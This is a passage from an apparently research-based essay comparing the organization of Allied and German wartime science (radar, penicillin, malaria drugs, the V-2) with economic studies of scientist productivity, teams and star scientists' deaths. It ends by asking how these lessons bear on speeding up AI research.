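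OSRD shared its findings selectively. The medical committee brought investigators together and circulated non-confidential progress reports. For security reasons, the weapons divisions told one another only what the work required. The German uranium program had a similar need-to-know rule, so the rule alone can't explain why the German groups learned so little from each other. OSRD softened its rule by giving related divisions some of the same members and assigning military liaison officers to each division. It also kept an office in London to trade results with the British.

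These arrangements often ran into problems. The Naval Research Laboratory saw OSRD as a competitor. Two divisions fought over radar-guided gunnery, which was part of both their jobs, and Bush settled at least one such dispute by decree. Military liaison officers kept moving to other posts just as they had learned the work.

The last step was to get a device into use. A transition office found a manufacturer to make enough units for a field test, whether one radar set or thousands of rockets. Soldiers who ran these tests alone often misused the equipment or drew the wrong conclusions, so OSRD began sending scientists with it.

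### Radar, penicillin and malaria

The American radar program began with help from Britain. In the fall of 1940 Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the British government on air defense, led a mission that brought the cavity magnetron to the United States. This small device produced powerful radio pulses with wavelengths of a few centimeters, so radar antennas could be made small enough to fit on an aircraft. OSRD opened the Radiation Laboratory at MIT that November with about 20 scientists. The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people, most of them in one building.

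Some people wanted to divide a laboratory of that size among several universities. OSRD refused because it thought the split would make the work less efficient and harder to keep secret. The parts of a radar set depend on one another, so a change to the transmitter can force changes in the antenna and the receiver. OSRD did move the jamming of enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard, because that work had different aims and required stricter secrecy.

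The Radiation Laboratory had expected to hand rough models to manufacturers and leave the rest to them. This failed because few companies had built anything similar. Companies then sent engineers to MIT to learn about a device before producing it, and in later years those engineers often stayed with a project from beginning to end. By 1945 the armed services had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar.

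The hard part of the penicillin work was production. Howard Florey's laboratory at Oxford had purified the drug from mold but could not make enough for human trials, so in 1941 Florey went to the United States for help. A Department of Agriculture laboratory worked on getting more penicillin out of the mold, while drug companies worked on manufacturing. The medical committee talked reluctant firms into taking part, passed information between them and negotiated waivers so that their cooperation would not break antitrust law, but it gave them no money for the manufacturing work.

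One patient needed about a million units of penicillin. In 1942 the companies made 40 million units a month, enough for about 40 people. In June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion, enough for 650,000. Shared information explains only part of this increase, because other government agencies recruited some 20 firms, supplied materials and helped to pay for the plants.

The medical committee also backed chemists who were trying to make penicillin without mold. They failed during the war, partly because the chemistry was harder than they expected and partly because the British and American teams shared too little. Backing synthesis was a sensible precaution, but it may have slowed production from mold. Some firms allegedly put off building factories for mold-grown penicillin because a synthetic process might soon make them worthless.

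Malaria research needed yet another arrangement. When Japan seized Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all its supply of quinine, the standard treatment. Many laboratories could search for a substitute at the same time because each compound could be tested independently. But they could easily duplicate tests or overlook a promising compound, so a central survey catalogued compounds, sent out bulletins and helped distribute candidates among testers. Firms could submit compounds in confidence, although Bush wanted more disclosure than the program's leader would allow.

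During the war, the large search for new malaria drugs mattered less than checking that an existing drug was safe and ordering soldiers to take it. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. The search produced chloroquine, which became a very important drug after the war but came too late to help during it. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a German drug already on sale before the war. They disliked it because it discolored their skin and upset their stomachs. After researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to take it, and by 1944 malaria had fallen sharply.

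Gross and Sampat conclude that work with closely connected parts belonged in one place, while separable work could be spread out. That is plausible, but nobody ran a dispersed radar program or a single large malaria laboratory for comparison. The outcomes also depended on how much people already knew. The basic science of radar was well understood in 1940, and the malaria drug atabrine already existed.

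### Air defense radar in Britain and Germany

British and German radar is the favorite example of good organization beating good equipment. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* (1997) credits Germany with some of the world's best radar designs in 1939 and calls Britain's Chain Home network a dead-end technology. Chain Home's towers were up to 350 feet high. It used relatively low frequencies because its builders used parts made for commercial radio stations (Engineering News, 2016). The main German early-warning set, Freya, worked at a much higher frequency.

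Which radar was better depends on the job, though. Judkins (2020), in *Dreams and Visions*, notes that German engineers developed Freya for coastal artillery and a second set, Würzburg, for antiaircraft guns. Gunners need an exact distance, so Würzburg displayed it around the edge of a round screen, on a scale over three times as long as the British one. The British mainly wanted early warning, and Chain Home could eventually detect aircraft 120 miles away, compared with about 75 miles for Freya.

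The British also started learning how to use radar before they had a working network. *Radar Contact!* (DeGering, 2018) describes trials that Tizard set up at the Biggin Hill airfield in August 1936. A team of four on the ground practiced guiding fighters toward bombers. At first they worked out each course with special rulers, which was too slow when the bombers turned. During one trial the station commander noticed a mistake, guessed a new heading by eye and got the pilot to the target. Tizard concluded that experienced controllers could do much of the work by instinct. The first exercise with a real radar station, a month after the trials began, failed badly.

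By 1940, radar reports went through a fixed series of steps. A radar station telephoned an aircraft's position to Fighter Command headquarters, where a filter room removed duplicates, since two stations often reported the same aircraft. The filtered positions went to regional groups and the smaller sectors within them, where plotters moved counters across a large map. The group commander decided which squadrons should take off, and a sector controller then told the pilots by radio where to fly.

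The system made serious mistakes. On August 15, 1940, inexperienced radar operators in northern England estimated a raid at about 30 aircraft, and the few fighters sent to meet it found more than 100. The regional controller then sent up squadrons from every airfield in the group.

German radar reporting had an early test on December 18, 1939, when 22 British bombers approached the naval base at Wilhelmshaven. According to the history blog Bored Historian (2016), a naval radar report took 20 minutes to reach the air force, and an officer at the fighter base dismissed a report from the air force's own station. Bomber Command Museum Archives' *Significant Operations* gives a more favorable account, in which a ground controller used Freya data to direct the fighters. Both accounts may be true of different parts of the day. The Germans shot down 12 of the 22 bombers despite any reporting failures.

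Germany's more damaging failure was that its air force did not understand the British system. In *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence*, Cox blames rivalry between German agencies, ten of which evaluated information on radar. The signals service knew that Britain had radar, but the air force's main intelligence assessment of July 16, 1940 left it out. By August the air force's intelligence chief, Joseph Schmid, knew that ground controllers were directing British fighters by radio. He concluded that this tied the fighters to their home stations and that a massed attack would meet only light opposition. In fact, large formations were easier to detect and follow.

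German bombers put several radar stations out of action in August. The British kept transmitting from damaged stations that could no longer receive echoes, and the Germans concluded that the attacks were not working and stopped. Cox thinks further attacks would have crippled the defense.

British intelligence also had organizational problems. At first nobody supplied German speakers to the posts that listened in on German fighter pilots. In June 1940, British intelligence estimated that Germany had 5,000 front-line aircraft, when the real number was about 2,000. Cox considers the overestimate mostly harmless, because it encouraged Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, to use his fighters sparingly, which was the right policy anyway.

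The Battle of Britain was only partly a case of better German radar sets losing to a better British system. Germany was the attacker, so its radar played little part, and British factories were building 450 to 500 fighters a month, far more than German intelligence thought possible. It is safer to conclude that Britain's mediocre radar network was good enough once people had spent four years practicing with it.

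The German technical lead also did not last. Germany's engineers were capable, but they fell behind because Germany stopped long-range research early in the war, a decision Judkins calls ill-advised. Germany adopted the magnetron only after 1943, by copying captured Allied equipment.

### Operational research

The radar exercises also gave rise to operational research, in which scientists use measurements and statistics to improve how armed forces use the equipment they already have. DeGering quotes a report on the August 1937 exercise that found a bottleneck in the telephone relay. Each group received positions from five stations, so the person reading them out had to work five times as fast as the observers. In *British Radar in WW2*, Robert Watson-Watt, who had led the team that developed Chain Home, thought it essential that the scientists belonged to the Air Staff and took part in planning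 operations.

The method soon spread to other services. The physicist Patrick Blackett led a group at the Admiralty that studied losses in Atlantic convoys. The group found that larger convoys had lost a smaller share of their ships, although the navy believed they were more dangerous. Convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5% of them, while convoys averaging 54 ships had lost only 1.1%.

The difference might have been a coincidence, for instance if the large convoys had sailed in safer months, so the group looked for an explanation. A submarine that got past the escorts sank about as many ships in a large convoy as in a small one. Doubling the number of ships also lengthens a convoy's perimeter only slightly, so the escorts have little more to guard. Larger convoys would therefore reduce losses without requiring more escorts.

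Both talent and organization contributed to this result. A few gifted scientists saw what career officers had missed, but they could only do so because the navy gave them access to its records and was willing to change its rules.

### The V-2 and German drug research

The German army's rocket program had many of the strengths of the Radiation Laboratory. Wernher von Braun's team could design, build and test rockets in one place, at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, and it had plenty of money. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942. No other country had anything like it, and Judkins notes that the Allies had no practical way to shoot one down.

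The V-2 achieved little as a weapon for the effort Germany put into it. Each rocket carried about a ton of explosive and could miss its target by miles. Germany fired roughly 3,000, so the whole campaign delivered less explosive than British bombers dropped on Dortmund in one day in March 1945. More people died as forced laborers making the V-2 than in the attacks.

Bush had also considered long-range rockets, but he put the atomic bomb ahead of them because he thought it was more likely to be ready during the war. The V-2 engineers were right that ballistic missiles would matter, but the missiles became decisive only later, with nuclear warheads. The V-2 program coordinated its researchers well and still wasted most of their work, because its leaders had chosen the wrong aim.

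German drug research was fast and useful. The Allies had cut off Germany's quinine in the First World War, and the chemical company I.G. Farben searched for substitutes between the wars. Its chemists developed atabrine, the drug that American soldiers ended up taking. They also made chloroquine in 1934 but set it aside as too toxic, and the American program later established its value through thousands of tests. The Americans were better at judging compounds, although the German chemists found good ones faster. Most of the German work was done by a company before the war, however, so it is weak evidence of how the Nazi state managed science.

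### Lindemann's laboratories and Bush's universities

The entrepreneur Steve Blank gives one version of a popular explanation for America's scientific lead in *How the U.S. Became A Science Superpower*. He writes that Winston Churchill's adviser Frederick Lindemann kept weapons research under central control in government laboratories, while Vannevar Bush handed it to university professors. In his account, Bush's approach gave the United States a lasting research system, which Britain lacked despite its brilliant discoveries.

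The history fits this contrast badly. The Chain Home network was on constant watch by April 1939, more than a year before Churchill became prime minister, and Lindemann had opposed the priorities behind it. American Heritage's *Whose Radar* cites Ronald Clark's argument, in his biography of Tizard, that Britain would have entered the summer of 1940 with a fatally weak Fighter Command if Lindemann had prevailed. British universities also supplied research as well as staff. Physicists at the University of Birmingham invented the cavity magnetron, and Florey's penicillin came from Oxford.

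Bush's system was also more centralized than the contrast implies. Gross and Sampat describe it as "centralized in direction but decentralized in performance". Bush approved the projects himself, and nearly all of MIT's money went to one laboratory that OSRD had created for the purpose.

Lindemann's closeness to Churchill was useful because it let him question the Air Ministry's figures as an outsider. In July 1940 he challenged its estimate that German bombers could drop 4,800 tons of bombs a day, which the ministry's own planners already thought too high. Cox reports that the ministry soon cut the figure to 1,800, with the help of newly decoded German messages.

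Blank concedes that Britain, which was bombed, blockaded and nearly bankrupt, could not have paid for an American-sized program under any adviser. This is the strongest objection to his account. His account is stronger for the years after 1945, when American universities kept their wartime staff, laboratories and funding habits, but that concerns how a research system grew over decades, not how fast either country solved its wartime problems.

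### Too many explanations for too few cases

Historians and economists study OSRD because it succeeded. Flexible contracts and liaison officers may have helped, but nobody knows how many failed programs had them too. Gross and Sampat list failed crisis programs as a question for future research. The V-2 program is a useful comparison because it had money, talent and a central laboratory and still did little for Germany's war effort.

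OSRD's wealth is harder to set aside, because its organization depended partly on money. Its annual budget rose from $6.2 million to $142.5 million in two years, and Gross and Sampat describe the budget as effectively unrestricted. Only a rich agency could have made some of OSRD's best-known management choices, such as paying for several methods at once, hiring without haggling, and starting to build factories before the research was finished. A poorer agency with equally good managers would have had to pick one method without knowing whether it would work.

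Comparing programs inside OSRD avoids the difference in wealth but introduces other differences. The radar, penicillin and malaria programs differed in how much scientists already knew, how easily they could divide the work and whether factories could make the result. There are at least as many possible explanations as programs, so to separate them a researcher would need hundreds of similar groups, some of which lost a leading scientist or a laboratory while the rest carried on as before.

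## Statistical studies of scientists, equipment and teams

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares what happens to research when a university department loses people and when it loses its buildings. It uses two events in Germany that together came close to an accidental experiment. In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. About 15% of the country's university researchers lost their posts within two years. A decade later, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings.

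### Dismissals and bombs

The economist Fabian Waldinger tracked the publications of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at German and Austrian universities until 1980. Some departments had lost scientists to Nazi dismissals, and some had lost buildings to Allied bombing. These losses allow a useful comparison because they had little to do with how well a department was doing. Scientists were dismissed for their Jewish ancestry or their politics. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many departments elsewhere lost nobody. Bombers targeted cities rather than individual laboratories, so a university's chemistry building could burn down while its physics building survived.

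A department that lost 10% of its scientists saw its output fall by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for one that lost 10% of its buildings. A standard deviation measures how far departments' output typically is from the average. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of a ranking of 100 would fall about eight places after losing the scientists and two after losing the buildings. The bombed departments later caught up, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later.

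The damage lasted because a department that had lost a leading chemist tended to hire weaker people, whereas a building could be replaced with money. Waldinger found that losing star scientists did far more harm than other losses, because stars attract other successful scientists.

This comparison is biased toward finding that talent matters more than resources. The dismissed scientists were often among the best in their fields, so a department that lost 10% of its staff usually lost more than 10% of its ability, whereas bombs hit good and bad laboratories alike. Buildings are also a poor proxy for equipment, especially for mathematicians, who can work in any room with a blackboard.

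Specialized equipment seems to be much harder to replace. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialized equipment produced substantially less research afterwards, and the decline persisted. So Waldinger's result may mostly show that buildings are easy to replace.

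Comparing German departments can also overstate the loss to science. If a good chemist turns down Göttingen and goes to Munich, Göttingen's output falls, but German chemistry as a whole may lose nothing. The comparison can miss losses too, because it leaves out anything that harmed all the departments. It therefore can't settle the popular argument, which Fraser makes in *How Nazi Germany lost the nuclear plot*, that the expulsions left Germany without the people it needed for a bomb.

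The war in Ukraine is a recent parallel, but it is harder to interpret. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers. About 5% of the most prolific scientists now publish with a foreign affiliation, and the fighting has damaged 22% of the top universities. Ukraine lost scientists and facilities at the same time, so it is unclear from the overall fall in output which loss mattered more.

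### The colleagues who stayed behind

A brilliant scientist might make colleagues more productive by answering their questions or spotting their mistakes. If so, the dismissals should also have made the scientists who kept their jobs less productive. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) tested this with a list of every physicist, chemist and mathematician teaching at the 33 German universities between 1925 and 1938. It compared scientists whose departments had lost colleagues with those in departments that had lost none.

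He found that scientists in the depleted departments kept publishing at about the rate expected from those in unaffected departments. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues with the same specialty, such as other theoretical physicists. The departments declined because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and hired weaker replacements.

By contrast, a scientist who lost a coauthor of average quality became about 13% less productive in physics and 16.5% less productive in chemistry, and the drop was larger when the coauthor was better. There was no drop for scientists who had not published with the coauthor in the four years before the dismissal. Part of the drop occurs because joint papers stop when one author leaves, but Waldinger found signs of a real effect beyond that. These figures come from the 2009 draft, and the abstract of the 2012 journal version mentions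 only the result for local colleagues, so they deserve somewhat less weight.

Many of these partnerships were between scientists at different universities. Physicists in Berlin and Munich could write to each other constantly, while a colleague down the corridor might be working on something unrelated. The loss seems to depend on whether two people were working on the same problem, which is closer to coordination than to the general benefit of having clever colleagues nearby.

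### What the émigré chemists changed in America

Other countries gained some of what Germany lost. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) measures this gain in chemistry, because chemists patent much of what they invent. It is harder to use patents to measure the work of émigrés who helped build the atomic bomb, since most of their results were secret.

Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. Moser and colleagues treated the US patent office's classes of invention as research fields. They compared the 60 fields in which the émigrés held patents with 106 in which other German chemists held patents but no émigrés did. American inventors' patents per field per year rose from 149 before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré fields, and from 218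 to 249 in the others. After adjusting for the age of each field and other differences, Moser and colleagues attribute a 31% increase in American patents to the émigrés, not counting the émigrés' own patents.

The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. The economists therefore used only the part of the émigrés' later activity that could be predicted from the dismissed chemists' fields before 1933, when nobody was choosing a specialty with American prospects in mind. This raised the estimate to 71%, possibly because American employers kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

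The growth came from newcomers to the émigrés' fields, while established American inventors did not become more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. The émigrés' co-inventors also became active, especially after 1940, as did the co-inventors of those co-inventors.

The professors alone are unlikely to have caused the 31% increase. It amounts to roughly 4,500 extra patents a year across the 60 fields, with some patents counted in more than one field, but only 13 of the émigré professors held any American patents. Moser and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that the professors' fields also indicate where a much larger group of less senior refugees worked. The estimates for individual years are also less certain when the model allows each field its own pre-1933 growth trend.

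In *Persecution and Escape*, Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022) found that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they had professional ties to people who had left in 1933 or 1934, so the refugees were also not simply the best of the dismissed scientists. The early émigrés helped others reach the same destination.

New talent does not always raise everyone's output. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same fields moved to the United States following the Soviet Union's collapse. The newcomers competed with them for a nearly fixed number of jobs and journal pages. Chemistry had room for more inventors, which may explain why Moser and colleagues reached a different result. Borjas and Doran also looked only at people already in the field, a group for which Moser and colleagues found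 no gain either.

### When a star dies

Sudden deaths of scientists provide another natural experiment, because their timing is largely unrelated to how productive the scientists' coauthors are about to be. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 scientists who had died suddenly while still doing research, out of 10,349 elite American life scientists. They matched each surviving coauthor with a similar scientist whose own star coauthor was still alive.

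After a star scientist died, their coauthors' output, counting papers in prestigious journals more heavily, fell and did not recover. The decline was 8% across all of a coauthor's papers and 5% across those written without the star, so the loss was more than the disappearance of joint work. An earlier draft, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang's *Superstar Extinction* (2007), used a sample of 137 stars and estimated a decline of 8 to 18%. The difference between the two versions makes the exact size of the effect uncertain.

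The economists then tried to find out what the coauthors had lost. Coauthors did not suffer more when the star had influence over grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which suggests that stars do not mainly supply money and connections. Working at the same institution as the star made no difference either. Coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's lost about 12%, and coauthors lost more when other scientists had cited the star heavily. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, although they could not rule out the loss of the star's help with journal editors.

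They also guessed that the death of a "humdrum" coauthor would do less damage. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell later found evidence against this guess when they studied ordinary American inventors in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018). Eight years after an inventor's early death, the surviving co-inventors produced about 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, and earned 4% less. The losses were concentrated in close-knit teams and grew with the time people had worked together. Patents differ from papers, but a good working partnership seems valuable even when neither partner is a star. Waldinger also mentions the economist Alexander Oettl, who found large losses when the dead coauthor had been especially helpful to colleagues, not only when they had been very productive.

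#### Room for outsiders

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looks beyond coauthors to whole fields. It tests the physicist Max Planck's complaint that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. The study covered 452 star life scientists who had died while still active, whether suddenly or from illness. It used the subject keywords that librarians attach to medical papers to identify the small fields in which each had worked. This produced 3,076 fields that had lost a star and about 31,000 similar fields that had not.

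After star scientists died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in these fields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the deaths, so the total rose by about 5%, a small enough increase that it could be due to chance. These counts exclude the stars' own papers, so a field could gain papers from others and still produce fewer in total than if the star had lived.

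The new papers came mostly from people outside the field, not from the star's competitors within it. They drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure in the field. They were also slower to enter the field when the star's former collaborators had power over funding or publication.

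So an outstanding scientist can help close colleagues and discourage other people from trying something different. It is hard to say whether the field is better off overall, because nobody knows what the outsiders would otherwise have worked on. Scientists who move into a field after its leading figure dies have usually left another one. The economists also warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do nearly all the work.

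### How unequal researchers are

Scientists differ far more in published output than people do in height or running speed. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors who publish a given number of papers falls roughly with the square of that number. For every hundred people who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and about one publishes ten. Even among the 112 stars in *Superstar Extinction*, the number of papers ranged from 25 to 473, and the number of citations from 435 to almost 39,000.

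In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, counted publications at several American laboratories and found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. He doubted that anybody was fifty times as clever, and suggested that writing a successful paper takes several abilities and that a person's output depends on the product of these abilities rather than their sum.

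Shockley listed eight:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. working on it
3. recognizing a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write it up
5. writing well enough
6. learning from criticism
7. submitting the paper to a journal
8. persisting with the changes the journal asks for

Call the strength of each ability F, with 1 for an average researcher. Productivity is then

P = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × … × F₈

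A researcher who is 25% better than average at all eight abilities has a P of 1.25⁸, or about six times the average, even though a 25% advantage in any one of them would be hard to notice. To produce fifty times the average, a researcher has to be about 63% better at each. Weaknesses also multiply, so someone who is 20% worse at all eight produces about a sixth of the average.

The model also explains how output is distributed. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. The logarithm of output should therefore follow a bell curve, and Shockley found that it roughly did.

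His eight abilities are those needed to publish papers, which is not quite the same as making discoveries, and five of them concern writing up the work and getting it into print. An organization can also supply some of the eight. Suppose one researcher is 25% better than average at the first four and another is 25% better at the last four. Each has a P of about 2.4, so working separately they produce about 4.9 between them. If each did only the stages they are good at, on both their projects, and nothing went wrong in the handover, they would produce about 11.9.

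Shockley's own career illustrates the risk of relying on talent alone. He had recruited an exceptional group of young scientists to his semiconductor company in California. In the year his paper came out, eight of them resigned because they could not stand his management. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which became far more successful than Shockley's company.

#### Credit and money

Other processes, such as compounding funding, can produce the same lopsided pattern without any difference in ability. Suppose one of two equally good scientists wins a grant by luck. If that scientist's laboratory then grows 25% more than the other's in each of eight funding rounds, it also ends up about six times as large, through the same multiplication that Shockley applied to skill.

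There is good evidence that early luck compounds. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young researchers who scored just above the cutoff for a Dutch grant with those who scored just below it. Over the next eight years, the winners collected more than twice as much research money. Part of the gap arose because the losers stopped applying.

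Reviewers also treat famous authors more leniently. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior coauthor. Of the reviewers who saw only the junior author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw only the laureate's.

A star's publication count also includes much work done by other people. The 452 stars who died had received an average of $16.6 million each from the NIH and published an average of 138 papers. Life-science papers usually list the head of the laboratory last and the junior scientist who carried out the work first, so a count of the head's papers measures the laboratory's output as much as the person's.

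Prestige alone probably does not explain most of the gap, though. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang found in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) that when scientists won a prestigious appointment, citations to their earlier papers rose only slightly and for a short time. The differences between researchers are real, but publication counts exaggerate them by an amount that nobody has measured well.

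### Separating people from their teams

Most papers now have several authors, which makes it difficult to tell who deserves the credit. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones addressed this problem in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019), using 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. They used the fact that people work in different teams over a career to give each person a citation score that accounts for their coauthors. They then tested how well the members' scores predicted the success of the team's work.

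Teams did substantially better than people working alone, but the advantage shrank when the members' scores were far apart. A team's result usually came close to the harmonic mean of the scores, which gives extra weight to low ones. For scores a and b, it is

2 / (1/a + 1/b)

If two scientists have scores of 10 and 2, their ordinary average is 6, but their harmonic mean is 3.3. Doubling the stronger scientist's score raises the harmonic mean only to 3.6, while doubling the weaker one's raises it to 5.7. On this evidence, adding an exceptional scientist to a mediocre team helps much less than improving the rest of the team.

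This pattern comes from coauthorship records, not an experiment. A leading chemist may keep the best ideas for strong colleagues and give a minor project to a student, and the resulting paper would earn few citations even if the student did excellent work. The pattern does fit Shockley's multiplication if a project needs each member for a different step, because one badly done step then spoils the rest.

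In *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (2021), Ajay Bhaskarabhatla, Luis Cabral, Deepak Hegde and Thomas Peeters followed American inventors over 37 years of patents to compare how much inventors and firms each influence output. They could separate the two influences because some inventors changed employers. Output that stays high at every firm an inventor joins is evidence of the inventor's influence, while a jump in output for everyone who joins a certain firm is evidence of the firm's. Differences between inventors explained five to ten times as much of the variation in output as differences between firms.

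That is the best statistical evidence for talent, but it measures how much firms differ, not how much organization matters. If every firm ran its laboratories equally well, differences between firms would explain nothing, yet a firm could still ruin its inventors' work by forbidding them to talk to each other.

#### Small teams and large ones

The best size for a team may depend on the kind of result wanted. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They looked at what later authors cite to distinguish work that sends a field in a new direction from work that develops existing ideas.

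Suppose a paper came out in 1990. If later authors cite it without citing the older papers in its reference list, it has probably replaced them. If they cite it together with those older papers, it has probably built on them. Let A be the number of later papers that cite only the 1990 paper, B the number that cite both it and its references, and C the number that cite only its references. The disruption score is

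D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

The disruption score runs from −1 for pure development to 1 for pure disruption. A 1987 paper by three physicists scores 0.86. It introduced self-organized criticality, which explains why avalanches in sandpiles, and perhaps earthquakes, come in all sizes. A 1995 paper by seven physicists scores −0.58, although it helped win a Nobel Prize. It reported an experiment that produced a state of matter Satyendra Nath Bose and Albert Einstein had predicted seventy years earlier, so later authors tend to cite it along with earlier work, which lowers its score.

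Papers, patents and software produced by large teams had lower disruption scores than those produced by small teams. Topic explained only a small part of the difference. Most of the difference also appeared within individual careers, as the same person tended to produce more disruptive work in a small team than in a large one.

The measure has since been criticized because reference lists have grown longer over the years. A later author is now more likely to cite both a paper and something in its reference list, which lowers the paper's score even if the work is just as original. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli reanalyzed the relationship between team size and the score in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation* (2025). They found that team size had only a very small effect, and that scores started to rise with team size above about eight authors. The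 finding for small teams may still hold in a weaker form, but it is no longer safe to say that every extra member makes a team less original.

Cause and effect are also unclear. People may form large teams because a problem is already well understood and needs a lot of labor, in which case keeping the team small would not lead to a breakthrough.

### Why the wartime cases look different

The statistical studies mostly find that people matter more than buildings and firms, but they also suggest that a field can withstand the loss of almost any individual. The wartime histories give much more weight to industry and management, though Ord thinks individuals may have changed the date of the atomic bomb by a year or more.

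Part of the disagreement over how much individuals matter is about the length of time considered. In fields that lost a star scientist, outsiders took about five years to publish enough extra papers to make up fully for the drop in the collaborators' output. The American gains from the émigré chemists were largest in the 1950s and early 1960s. A loss that takes a field five years to repair could decide a war, even if it is hardly noticeable in the history of a science.

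The studies also report averages, and an average decline of 5 to 8% is compatible with a few people mattering enormously. A typical star in the life sciences has many capable rivals, and most of the 112 whose sudden deaths economists studied were not irreplaceable in the way that John von Neumann may have been for implosion.

Waldinger's finding that local colleagues did not matter is compatible with OSRD's decision to keep most radar work in one building, though the two seem to conflict. Being close together is more valuable when people's work has to fit together. The radar engineers were building parts of the same device, while university scientists in the 1930s could each choose their own problem, so a count of physics papers is weak evidence about how much proximity helps a project like radar.

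The largest difference is in how much was missing. Waldinger estimated the effect of losing a tenth of a department's scientists or buildings, whereas Britain's bomb program lacked almost all of the industry it needed. The effect of a small loss can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. In the alloy laboratory, six researchers have twelve good ideas but the furnace can test only four, so losing one researcher doesn't reduce the number of alloys tested. Losing five would reduce it to two, but a statistician who observed only the loss of one would conclude that talent doesn't matter there.

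The same problem affects organization more severely, because organization hardly varied in most of these studies. German professors before and after 1933 worked in similar departments, published in the same journals and wrote to whomever they liked. American firms that compete for the same inventors probably also copy each other's methods. The wartime programs differed in exactly the features these institutions shared. Comparing ordinary departments could not have revealed the harm done by a rivalry like the one between the German reactor groups.

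During the First World War, scientists on the two sides lost access to each other's journals, and afterwards the Allies kept Germans and Austrians out of international conferences. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, compared scientists who had relied on the best recent foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from home. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned a Nobel nomination. These were the same scientists as before the war, now without easy access to what the best scientists abroad had discovered.

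## Whether wartime lessons carry over to AI research

Ord wrote his history of the atomic bomb partly because he thought it might help people who are developing AI. One way to apply the wartime cases is as an argument against expecting too much from copied researchers:

1. Wartime research sped up mainly because governments reorganized it and gave it far more resources.
2. AI research resembles wartime research in the ways that matter.
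3. So copies of a brilliant AI researcher, without better organization or more equipment, would speed up AI research less than people expect.

The same premises also support a very different proposal, that a government start a Manhattan Project for AI. If money and management produced the bomb, perhaps they could produce advanced AI too.

### Did talent matter less?

Judging by the Manhattan Project's budget, talent seems to have mattered less than organization. Most of the money went to factories and only 4% to Los Alamos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later called the project "mostly engineering", a remark quoted in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*.

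The American program had many of the same leading scientists before and after its budget rose a hundredfold, so their talent, however important, can't explain any change in its progress. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) argues that the project depended on a historically unusual concentration of experts, formed when refugees from Europe joined a strong young generation of American physicists. A country without those people might have spent as much and got nothing. The American case shows what money and management can do once excellent scientists are available, but not what many more scientists as good as Fermi would have added.

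Copies of the best physicists would probably have been useful during the war. Gross and Sampat report that OSRD had to ration people more than money when it chose between projects. In 1940, some members of Bush's committee doubted that they could spare any first-rate physicists for uranium. If Bush could have copied his best physicists, he could have staffed both radar and fission without taking people from either. The copies would have helped much less at Oak Ridge, which needed buildings and magnets.

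It is fair to say that organization and resources caused most of the wartime acceleration, but that doesn't mean extra talent would have achieved little.

### How AI research differs from the bomb

Martin and Halina were arguing against crash programs for AI, not about copied researchers, so the differences they list need a second look here.

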